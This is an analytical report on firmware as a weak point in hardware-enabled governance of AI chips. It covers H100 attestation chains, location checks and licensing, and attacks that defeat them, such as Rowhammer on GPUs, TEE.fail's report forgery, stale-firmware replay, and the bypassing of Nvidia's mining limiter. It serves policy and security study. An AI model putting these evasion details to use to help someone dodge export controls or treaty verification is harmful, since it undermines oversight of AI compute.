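# Firmware compromise as a threat to hardware-enabled governance of AI chips

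## What governance proposals ask of AI chips, and the firmware beneath them

Hardware-enabled governance is a family of proposals for enforcing rules on artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. These AI chips are data-centre accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, that perform the arithmetic of large AI models far faster than general-purpose processors. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of such a chip, or of the low-level software that manages it, that reports on or restricts the chip's use to help enforce a rule, such as an export control, a domestic reporting duty or a treaty between states. The proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while anyone can copy data and algorithms.

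Most of these mechanisms run at least partly in firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, below the operating system. The manufacturer writes the firmware, but the chip's owner has the machine it runs on. A government that uses such a mechanism therefore relies on code that the regulated party may have good reason to attack.

### Where the proposals come from

The idea of hardware-enabled governance grew out of export controls. In December 2021, *Digitizing Export Controls*, by William Reinsch and Emily Benson and published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined whether new hardware and software could track exported goods and restrict them to authorised users. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. When it tightened the rules, the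 Commerce Department asked industry for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls.

Two reports responded within months. On 8 January 2024 the Center for a New American Security published *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, produced with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report introduced the term "on-chip governance" and argued that export controls must be very broad to work, which harms American chip firms, and that smugglers evade them anyway. Ten days later Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle refers directly to the Commerce Department's offer of exemptions. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled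 Governance Mechanisms*, the RAND report analyses both the uses of such mechanisms and the threats to them.

CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Once a chip leaves the exporter, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to learn who holds it, so the controls apply to every buyer alike.

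*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) widened the purpose of governing AI chips to include possible use in arms control. It suggests that rival governments that do not trust each other's declarations might trust a measurement that neither side can falsify. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

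### What the chip would have to do

One function that governance proposals ask of AI chips is attestation, in which a chip reports its identity and the firmware it loaded. The chip signs the report with a secret key and sends it to a verifier, who checks the signature against the matching public key. O'Gara and colleagues propose extending these reports to cover how much computation a chip has performed, what kind of work it did, and perhaps properties of the training data.

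Of the proposed functions, location verification addresses chip smuggling most directly. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. The US Congress has taken up this mechanism in the Chip Security Act.

The remaining proposals restrict what the chip can do. Under offline licensing, the chip needs a signed file authorising a set amount of computation, and it slows or stops when that allowance runs out. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences that unlock features of a processor. Kulp's group at RAND also described a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with any chip outside the group. A buyer could then run ordinary workloads but could not join thousands of chips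 into a cluster for training a frontier model.

A firmware flaw can defeat each of these mechanisms. Compromised firmware can sign a false measurement. It can expose the secret key, and an owner who copies that key to a second chip can answer location challenges from wherever that chip is. It can also skip the licence check or reset the meter.

The proposals that could be implemented soonest rely most on firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that a firmware update could enable existing chips to support licensing within a year if they already had three common security features. CNAS also put firmware updates first in its staged plan, followed by tamper-evident and finally tamper-proof hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*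 (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that software location checks are near-term, while off-switches in the silicon and attestation that could withstand attack by a state still need research. Ansari adds a further four years for new chips to spread widely enough to matter. New firmware is therefore the only way to add a rule to chips already in data centres.

### The layers of an AI server

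Firmware sits in the middle of a stack, and different parties control different layers. The table lists the layers from the bottom up. The management controller is a separate small computer beside the main one, with its own connections to the network and to the server's parts.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon and fuses | Circuits, plus one-time links that store keys and settings | The designer and the factory; after sale, a laboratory able to edit circuits | The designer; outsiders who dismantle and image sample chips |
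| Boot ROM | First code the chip runs | Nobody after manufacture | The designer; outsiders who manage to extract it |
| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the AI chip | The chip maker, through signed releases; the owner chooses when to install them | The chip maker; outsiders see mostly compiled code |
| Processor microcode | Defines how the main processor's instructions behave | Intel or AMD, through signed updates | Intel or AMD, which do not document its format |
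| Management controller | Administers the server, even when it is off | The server maker, and anyone with administrator rights over it | The server maker; the owner, by copying its memory |
| Driver | Passes work from the operating system to the AI chip | The chip maker, and in practice the owner | Anyone, for the parts with public source code |
| Operating system | Runs the owner's programs | The owner | The owner, and anyone if the code is public |

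Manufacturers control the lower layers, and owners control the upper ones. No regulator appears in the table. A government that wanted to examine the GPU firmware would need the chip maker's cooperation or a team of reverse engineers.

Secure boot keeps the owner from simply replacing the middle layers. It is a start-up process in which each stage checks the digital signature of the next before running it. The manufacturer makes these signatures with a secret signing key. Nothing checks the first component in the chain, which is called the root of trust because every later stage assumes that it is correct. On the H100, the root of trust consists of the boot ROM and keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. Nvidia cannot patch a mistake in the boot ROM, so fixing one requires replacing the chip.

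*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the H100's protected computing mode, traces the rest of the chain. It starts with an external security chip, where the board has one, and continues through an internal security processor called the FSP, then the GSP, which manages the GPU, and finally a security engine called SEC2. Nvidia usually ships the GSP's firmware inside its driver releases, so one download updates two layers of the table. The analysis had to rely on a post by an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum for this order, and the exact handoff between the last two engines remains unclear because it happens inside the hardware. A treaty inspector is unlikely to reconstruct how the chip starts more fully than these outside specialists could.

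The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and it is usually larger than the claim suggests. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that an Nvidia H100 offers its protected mode only on a server whose main processor has a comparable one, and names AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. A claim about work done in the H100's protected mode can thus depend on AMD's or Intel's firmware as well as Nvidia's.

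AMD's server processors show the risk of that dependence. They contain a small security processor with its own chain of signed firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recounts that on the first Zen generation, a flaw in the loading sequence allowed firmware without a valid AMD signature to run, and that researchers later bypassed the signature check with precisely timed hardware faults. The paper's own attack, on the EPYC Milan generation, needs only software to extract the root seed behind the key with which the processor signs its attestation reports. Once that seed is extracted, a correctly signed report that the firmware is up to date no longer proves that it is.

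The silicon beneath the firmware also has weaknesses. The hardware engineer who writes bunniestudios orders them by depth, from logical errors in the circuit, to secrets that leak through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, to stored secrets that can be read directly from the chip's physical structure. The deeper the weakness, the more an attacker needs physical access to exploit it.

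### When the owner is the attacker

Designers of ordinary chip security assume that the owner is on the defender's side. The H100's protected mode, for example, lets a customer rent a chip in someone else's data centre without exposing data to the operator's software or to other customers. Designers of such systems usually exclude physical attacks from the threat model, the list of attackers and methods that a design must withstand. According to RAND, the H100's features do not protect the GPU itself against physical attack.

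In hardware-enabled governance, the users themselves could be the attackers, as O'Gara and colleagues note. The owner has physical access to the chip, can spend months attacking it, can buy spare chips to ruin, and may have a government's support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and considers a state that enlists chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the verifier. Many of the security experts interviewed for the paper remarked on how far this departs from their usual assumptions.

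Not every rule faces such a determined opponent, so CNAS distinguished three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they spend very heavily and do not care who knows. An established cloud company under domestic law probably belongs in the first context, a treaty member that cheats in the second, and a state that has left the treaty in the third.

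Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by who they are and what equipment they can use. The lowest tier is commercial firms trying to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly use logical attacks, such as modifying firmware where secure boot is weak or exploiting a flaw in the licence check. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also use selective physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to recover a key or disturbing its voltage so that a check fails. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and rewire its circuits. They may also be able to plant a flaw during design or manufacturing that would affect an entire production run. Ansari concludes that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the lower two tiers, and should leave evidence that inspectors can find when the attacker is a state.

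The two schemes do not match exactly. A smuggler in a country that tolerates the trade may have a modest budget but no fear of discovery, and so falls between CNAS's contexts. Evidence of tampering does little good in that case because no inspector will look at the chip.

### The cost per chip

Firmware flaws deserve more attention than attacks on individual chips because of how the costs spread. Let F be the one-time cost of finding and developing an attack, N the number of chips the attacker wants to free from the rule, and c the cost of applying the attack to each chip. Then

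cost per chip = F/N + c.

A reasonable starting point for N is the scale at which protection starts to matter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and treats a clandestine project with about $1 billion as the main threat. The other figures here are illustrative and do not come from any measured attack. Suppose that F is $5 million for either kind of attack, and that c is close to zero for firmware, because a script can install the altered code on every server, and $5,000 for laboratory work.

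| Chips (N) | Firmware attack, cost per chip | Laboratory attack, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $5,500 |
| 100,000 | $50 | $5,050 |

For a hundred chips, the two methods cost almost the same, and neither is worthwhile if a chip sells for, say, $30,000. For 10,000 chips, the firmware attack costs less than 2 per cent of that price per chip. The laboratory attack costs at least $5,000 per chip, however many chips the attacker has.

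On these numbers, Ansari goes too far in calling it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, even for a highly capable attacker. Laboratory work on 10,000 chips would cost $55 million, compared with $300 million for the chips themselves, and Petrie's billion-dollar project could afford to spend $100,000 on each chip. Damage and delay are more serious obstacles. If the work ruins one chip in five, the cost per working chip rises to about $14,250. If each chip needs a full day on one instrument, 10,000 chips need more than 27 years of instrument time. Both obstacles could shrink. Electron microscopes and ion-beam tools are getting cheaper, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

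Defenders can also raise the first term. If chips came in five designs, each with its own flaws, the attacker would have to pay F five times, and the cost of the firmware attack on 10,000 chips would rise from $500 to $2,500 per chip. The cost of the laboratory attack would rise only from $5,500 to $7,500, so diversity helps most against the cheapest attack. Patches also help, because each one installed forces the attacker to find another flaw, but the owner decides when to install them. CNAS proposed a hardened security module that would stop a chip from running without current firmware, which would solve this problem as long as the module is secure. If the check is in firmware that the owner already controls, the owner can skip it.

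The formula leaves out the attacker's fear of being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell to AI agreements. In this model, a covert attacker refrains from cheating when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Opening a chip raises that probability, since inspectors can look for broken seals and altered packaging. A firmware attack over the network leaves the seals intact, so it may be safer for a covert attacker as well as cheaper.

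Some physical attacks scale almost as well as firmware attacks. If many chips share one secret, extracting it from a single chip puts the cost into F and leaves c near zero for the others, which is why Petrie recommends that any secret stored on a chip be unique. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips could also get around limits on cluster size by passing averaged training updates between groups that are supposed to be separate. An attacker would have to open only those few chips and could leave the firmware, seals and limits on the rest intact.

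## What a signed report from an Nvidia GPU proves

The H100 can already attest to its own firmware in a signed report. Nvidia introduced this along with the chip's protected mode, which it calls GPU Confidential Computing, so that cloud customers could confirm that a chip was genuine before sending it data. Unlike those customers, the owner of a chip under an export control or a treaty may not want the report to be accurate.

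Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They worked on a server with eight H100s and two AMD processors. Because Nvidia does not publish the source code of the GPU's firmware, they studied it indirectly. They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to log the drivers' exchanges with the GPU, substituted their own version of a library that Nvidia's closed software calls, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. Parts of their account are therefore inference, which they label as such.

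### From power-on to protected mode

On boards with an external security chip, the Microchip CEC1736, both that chip and the boot ROM of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP) check the FSP's firmware.

In the next stage, Nvidia's driver runs on the server's main processor and unpacks two pieces of firmware for the GSP, or GPU System Processor. These are a small loader and the resource manager, the program that controls the GPU while it runs. The driver puts both in ordinary system memory, where the owner can alter them, and sends the FSP the loader's address, hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the loader, verifies Nvidia's signature and starts it, and the loader then copies and verifies the resource manager. Because the FSP and the loader copy the firmware before checking it, the owner gains nothing by swapping the file in system memory after the check.

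Arm's Mali GPUs show what can happen without these checks. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) explains that their drivers load the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary directory without verifying a signature. In the MOLE attack, researchers who controlled the operating system replaced that firmware, copied protected data out of GPU memory at more than 40 megabytes per second, and could change the output of AI models while the system appeared to work normally. A server's owner controls its operating system, so the owner could remove a governance rule in unsigned firmware by replacing the firmware.

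SEC2, the security engine at the end of the H100's chain, is the least clear part. Gu's team found evidence that SEC2 sets up the protected region of GPU memory and produces the attestation report, but an Nvidia conference talk assigned both jobs to the FSP. Gu's team considers the difference unimportant for security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has to trust the whole chip. But an inspector who wanted to audit the code that signs reports would not know which firmware to ask for. The answer may also change between generations, since Nvidia's driver code suggests that from Blackwell, the architecture that followed the H100's, SEC2 can start the GSP itself.

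### The keys and the 64 measurements

Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into each H100 at manufacture and signs a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes. Written as a formula,

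attestation key = f(S, H(firmware)),

where S is the fused secret, H is the hash function and f is a function that turns the two inputs into a key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

This derivation limits the damage if an attacker exploits a flawed release and steals its attestation key, because a corrected release has different measurements and therefore a different key. It offers no such protection if the attacker steals S or the identity key, since they could then create and certify an attestation key for any firmware. The extraction of the root seed from AMD's Milan processors was a theft of this more serious kind.

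To check an H100, a verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It then checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. If the chain passes, the verifier requests the report. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component or setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them, and compares them with the records, failing the check if any do not match.

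| What the verifier uses | Where it comes from | Whose key or word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity certificate | GPU | Nvidia |
| Attestation certificate | GPU | The chip's fused identity key |
| Two intermediate certificates | Driver on the server | Nvidia |
| Root certificate | The verifier's own copy | Nvidia |
| Revocation status | Nvidia's online service | Nvidia |
| Report with 64 records | GPU | The chip's attestation key |
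| Reference measurements | Nvidia's online service | Nvidia |

Nvidia writes the firmware, certifies the chips, publishes the hashes that the firmware should produce and decides which certificates remain valid. A passing report is therefore evidence that the chip loaded firmware Nvidia released, but not that the firmware does what a treaty requires. A government that suspects Nvidia of cooperating with Washington learns little from such a report. The check would also pass malicious firmware if someone with Nvidia's signing keys signed both the firmware and its reference measurements.

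Nvidia intends the verifier to run inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, which the main processor encrypts to keep out the data centre's operator. A regulator cannot run its verifier on a machine that belongs to the party it is checking, so the regulator would have to send a nonce from its own computers and check the signed answer there.

A failed report is also ambiguous, because attestation can fail on a genuine chip with genuine firmware. According to an Nvidia advisory, the company repairs some GPUs of the H100's generation by programming fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels. The repaired chip works normally, but its measurements change, and drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the new values, so attestation fails. Nvidia recommends upgrading the driver and showing the advisory to security teams in the meantime. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM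 attestation* lists another known issue, in which GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatch in the record at index 9.

A cloud customer loses an afternoon to such a failure, but an inspector cannot easily tell it from tampering. Suppose that one chip in a thousand fails for a harmless reason. A fleet of 100,000 chips would then produce 100 failures, and an owner who had tampered with five more could give the same explanation for all 105. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that also uses attestation, has the same problem. Inspectors could reduce the ambiguity by asking Nvidia for the serial numbers of repaired chips, but they would then rely on Nvidia for one more thing.

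### What outsiders have been able to test

Once the firmware is running, the GSP and the driver agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it to protect traffic between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU also blocks access to most of its control registers, the small storage locations through which software reads and changes its settings. Gu's team tested this by reading a 16-megabyte window of registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value. In protected mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, and 1,042 fields, about 0.02 per cent, still returned something else.

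Some of those fields have to stay open so that the operator can manage the card. Nvidia has not documented what each one does, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* asks the company to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show that the host could change any setting through them. Without the manufacturer's help, an outsider can conclude little from such a scan. Even after 4.2 million reads, the team could not tell whether a zero meant a hidden register or an empty address.

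The messages between the driver and the GSP are a more concrete weakness because they pass through memory that the host can read and write. Nvidia encrypts the content of each command but leaves most of the metadata unencrypted, including sequence numbers, the number of parts in a message, and the pointers that mark which command comes next. An operator can use this metadata to follow the traffic and sometimes infer a command's type, and might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers, without breaking the encryption. Gu's team found a similar gap in memory scrubbing, the erasure of sensitive data before the GPU reuses its memory. The host cannot forge the signed scrubbing commands, but it can tamper with the signals that report their completion.

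The paper presents these as partial losses of integrity, and the team did not use them to take over a GPU. They matter more for governance than for cloud computing. A cloud customer loses little if the host delays a management command, but if a licensing scheme sent its limits to the GPU as commands over the same channel, an owner who could drop or repeat a command might avoid a new limit or restore an old one. Gu's team recommends encrypting the metadata too. The security of the data path that carries the AI workload remains an open question because Nvidia keeps its code closed.

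The H100 has also passed a formal outside test, FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 2 (certificate 5446), according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the process. FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic products, and federal agencies must use products that meet it to protect sensitive data.

The standard has four levels. At Level 2, a laboratory checks that the approved cryptographic functions work correctly and that physical tampering leaves visible evidence. Level 3 adds a requirement for circuits that detect an intrusion and erase the keys, and Level 4 adds protection against deliberately induced faults. Level 2 testing does not check whether an owner with a good laboratory could extract the identity key. It also does not look for exploitable bugs in the rest of the GPU's firmware, where a licence check or a usage meter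 would probably sit.

### Changes after the firmware has loaded

The records in a report describe the firmware that the chip loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in the resource manager an hour later, the hash of that firmware is still correct. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. A reply in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, advises customers to repeat the attestation periodically while the GPU is working. This would reveal a GPU that had left protected mode, but if the hashes still date from start-up, it would miss code that an attacker had injected since then.

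Two attacks from the University of Toronto show that an attacker can change a lot in a GPU without changing its firmware. Both rely on Rowhammer, an effect in which rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to corrupt a GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. An unprivileged program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. The team copied secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and, by altering one branch in the code of another library, cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80 per cent to zero.

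The researchers then extended the attack from the GPU to the server, gaining full control of its operating system by corrupting data that Nvidia's driver trusts. This worked even though the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of system memory a device can access, was switched on. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the entire compromise took under 20 seconds on the test card, an RTX A6000 workstation GPU.

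GPUBreach assumed that error correction was off, which is realistic for some rented cards. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that offered A6000 and A4000 GPUs with error correction off by default. Nvidia had recommended error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer, but it can slow these GPUs by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of their memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated that defence. On four workstation cards with error correction off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack on a GPU. Error correction adds one byte of code to each block of 16 bytes, which can repair one wrong bit and detect two. The number of flips matters because three wrong bits in a block can look like a single error, in which case the "repair" corrupts a fourth bit and the GPU keeps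 running without raising an alarm.

With error correction on, the team recorded 94 detected but uncorrectable errors on the A6000 and one silent corruption. A detected error stops all work on the card until a reset, so an attacker could crash the GPU about once an hour. The silent corruption was enough to gain full control of the server even with the IOMMU on. The team also exploited some of the detected errors, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, but this worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

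The results do not extend to every Nvidia product.

| GPUs | Memory type | Result with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Bit flips; the cloud provider did not let the team turn error correction on |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Bit flips; full control of the server even with error correction on |
| L4, L40 and RTX Ada workstation cards | Newer GDDR6 | No bit flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No bit flips |
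| A30 | HBM2 | No bit flips |
| H100 | HBM3 | Not tested |

A card that shows no bit flips may resist Rowhammer or may only need a different access pattern, and Lin and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They note that newer data-centre GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes the GPUs harder to crash but would not stop silent corruption. GPUBreach cites an earlier Nvidia notice as suggesting that the H100's generation may be affected, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on an H100. The four vulnerable cards also predate Nvidia's protected mode, so neither attack has been carried out on a GPU capable of attestation.

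The most dramatic result of this work, full control of the server, matters least for governance, because an owner who wants to escape a rule already has it. Access to all of the GPU's memory is more useful, because a usage count or a remaining licence allowance might be stored there. The published attacks altered page tables, library code and driver data but not the firmware files, so a similar attack on a GPU with attestation would not change the hashes. The recommended defence is error correction, but on the workstation cards the owner or cloud provider decides whether to use it, and an owner who wants the bits to flip will turn it off.

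The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that Nvidia responded with a notice on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, Nvidia recommends error correction together with a properly configured IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors, and data-centre products where users need higher assurance. OSG adds that error correction alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update does not fully fix a weakness in the hardware.

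### Genuine firmware with known flaws

An old release of Nvidia's firmware can pass attestation as easily as a new one, because the verifier reads the version from the report and downloads the reference measurements for that version. An H100 with a two-year-old driver matches the two-year-old references, as long as Nvidia still publishes them and their certificates remain valid. The signature and hashes can pass these checks even though the firmware may contain a flaw that attackers have known about for a year.

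Rollback protection on the chip can prevent an owner from returning to older, flawed firmware. In Hasan's proposed design for Mali GPUs, a protected part of the main processor accepts firmware only if its version number is higher than the last one it accepted. Hasan tested this rule in software emulation, not on a real GPU. The rule also doesn't force owners to update, so an owner can stay on a flawed version by never installing a newer one.

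A verifier can close that gap by refusing reports from versions below a minimum. To set the minimum, a regulator has to know which releases contain serious firmware flaws. Nvidia's page thanking outside researchers lists their names beside CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The 2026 entries include CVE-2026-24182, credited to the firmware-security company Binarly, and four credited to Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov. The page does not name the affected products or components, so a reader cannot tell from it which of these flaws, if any, are in GPU firmware. Nvidia puts those details in separate security bulletins. A regulator would need staff to read each bulletin and judge whether the flaw could defeat a governance mechanism, which Nvidia's severity ratings do not measure.

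A minimum version rule also has to give honest owners time to update. Operators of large clusters test new drivers before installing them, and a rule that allowed 90 days for testing would also give an attacker 90 days to use a published flaw. The rule does nothing about a flaw before it is published. The Toronto team told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, 114 days before the August notice, and a minimum version would not have helped during that time. It would not help now either, because no release removes the flaw.

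### Reports from a different machine

A verifier with a valid signature still has to assume that the signing key never left its chip and that the chip belongs to the machine under inspection. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik showed that both assumptions can fail on current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area inside a processor, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each create one for an entire virtual machine.

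The attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between a server's main processor and its memory and records the traffic between them. Intel and AMD encrypt that traffic, but on the Intel processors the team tested, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can see when a value repeats, and the pattern of repeats can reveal secrets. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that design's guarantees to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

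Physical attacks of this kind were thought to be expensive, and one earlier estimate put the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and carried out the first such attack on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They extracted the key that certifies a fully updated Intel server's attestation reports, which let them sign false reports on any computer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack took about 15 minutes, and the team produced a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's newest processors, the team extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine.

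The attack affected Nvidia indirectly, through applications built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in Intel's protected virtual machines. The team forged an Intel report to hide that the virtual machine had no protection, then presented an Nvidia attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as if it were local. The applications accepted it and ran their workloads unprotected. The GPU's report was genuine, but nothing reliable tied it to the machine that presented it. The team did not steal a key from an H100, whose memory sits inside the chip's package, out of an interposer's reach.

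A nonce proves that a report is fresh, but a dishonest machine can still forward the nonce to a distant GPU and pass the answer back. Some newer services check the processor and the GPU together. Intel (2026) offers a combined check of a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, defines a format for results showing that the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs are cryptographically bound to one another. These checks make it harder to mix parts from different machines, but they still depend on the processor's attestation key, which TEE.fail extracted.

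A regulator would have an advantage over the customers of those applications if it kept a register of GPU identity certificates. Each H100 has its own certificate, so the regulator would notice one GPU signing reports for fifty machines. An owner would need a separate genuine GPU for each machine it falsely reported. The register would therefore expose an operator who tried to inflate the number of chips in a declared data centre, but it would not reveal which machine was doing the work.

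The attack is also quick to repeat. A set of 10,000 H100s in eight-GPU servers would fill 1,250 machines, and one interposer could process them all in about 13 days at 15 minutes per machine, excluding preparation. An owner may not need to attack every machine, since a single stolen Intel key can sign reports for any number of machines until Intel learns of the theft and revokes it. In the cost formula, TEE.fail therefore has a low cost per chip, like a firmware attack, although it is a physical attack.

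AMD and Intel do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company will provide no mitigation, because it does not claim that SEV-SNP resists physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, according to the Ethereum forum post, and assigned no CVE. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so existing processors will remain vulnerable.

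These replies are consistent with what the companies sell, since a cloud customer can choose a provider that keeps strangers away from the servers. Intel and AMD do not vouch for the processor's reports under the conditions an export-controlled H100 would face in a smuggler's building.

Chuang and colleagues report that operators of affected services have responded by checking where the hardware is. Some try to verify that a processor is in a trusted cloud company's data centre, and others accept only listed processors in places they know to be physically secure. Remote location checks for AI chips instead use a signature to infer where the chip is. If a key can be trusted only when the hardware is already in a safe place, these checks are weakest for missing chips, which they are meant to find. Inspectors would then need another way to recognise a chip, such as a physical trait that does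 not depend on a stored secret.

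## Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter, 2021–2022

Attestation only reports on a chip, whereas Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter restricted what a chip could do. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that mined cryptocurrency at half speed, and many buyers had a financial reason to remove the restriction. The limiter is the closest precedent for a rule enforced on a chip whose owner wants to evade it.

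Nvidia introduced the limiter in response to a shortage of graphics cards. Miners were buying up cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers and using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people in new coins for computing enormous numbers of hashes. A card's earnings depended on its hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

### What Nvidia built

A week before the RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021, Nvidia announced that the card's driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50 per cent (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia also launched CMP, a separate line of mining cards without display outputs.

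Ethereum mining was easy to recognise. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) explained that mining consists almost entirely of reads from random memory addresses and that its speed is limited by the card's memory. Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other program. The driver also checked for signs of a mining rig, such as a card with no monitor attached or one on the narrowest type of connection to the main processor.

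To stop owners from disabling the limiter by editing the driver, the cards checked Nvidia's signatures on both the driver and the VBIOS. An Nvidia spokesman described this as a "secure handshake" between driver, silicon and firmware that prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*. In December 2021, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still believed that a full unlock would not be possible, because the cards worked only with Nvidia's own drivers, ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021) reported.

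### How the limit failed

| Date | What happened | Hash rate, before and after | Layer that failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia released a driver without the full limit | RTX 3060: 25 to 45–50 MH/s | Nvidia's release process | Mistake |
| August 2021 | NBMiner, a mining program, worked around the limit | 50% to 68–70% of full speed | Probably the driver's detection of mining | Flaw in recognising the workload |
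| October 2021 | T-Rex, another mining program, mined two currencies at once | Put the remaining 30% to use | The limit's scope | Flaw in recognising the workload |
| May 2022 | NiceHash, a mining company, restored full speed | RTX 3080 Ti: 77 to 108–110 MH/s | Unpublished; probably the driver | Probably the same |
| Weeks later | NiceHash recovered 90% on the newest version of the limiter | RTX 3080 12GB: about 65 to 104 MH/s | Unpublished | Unknown |

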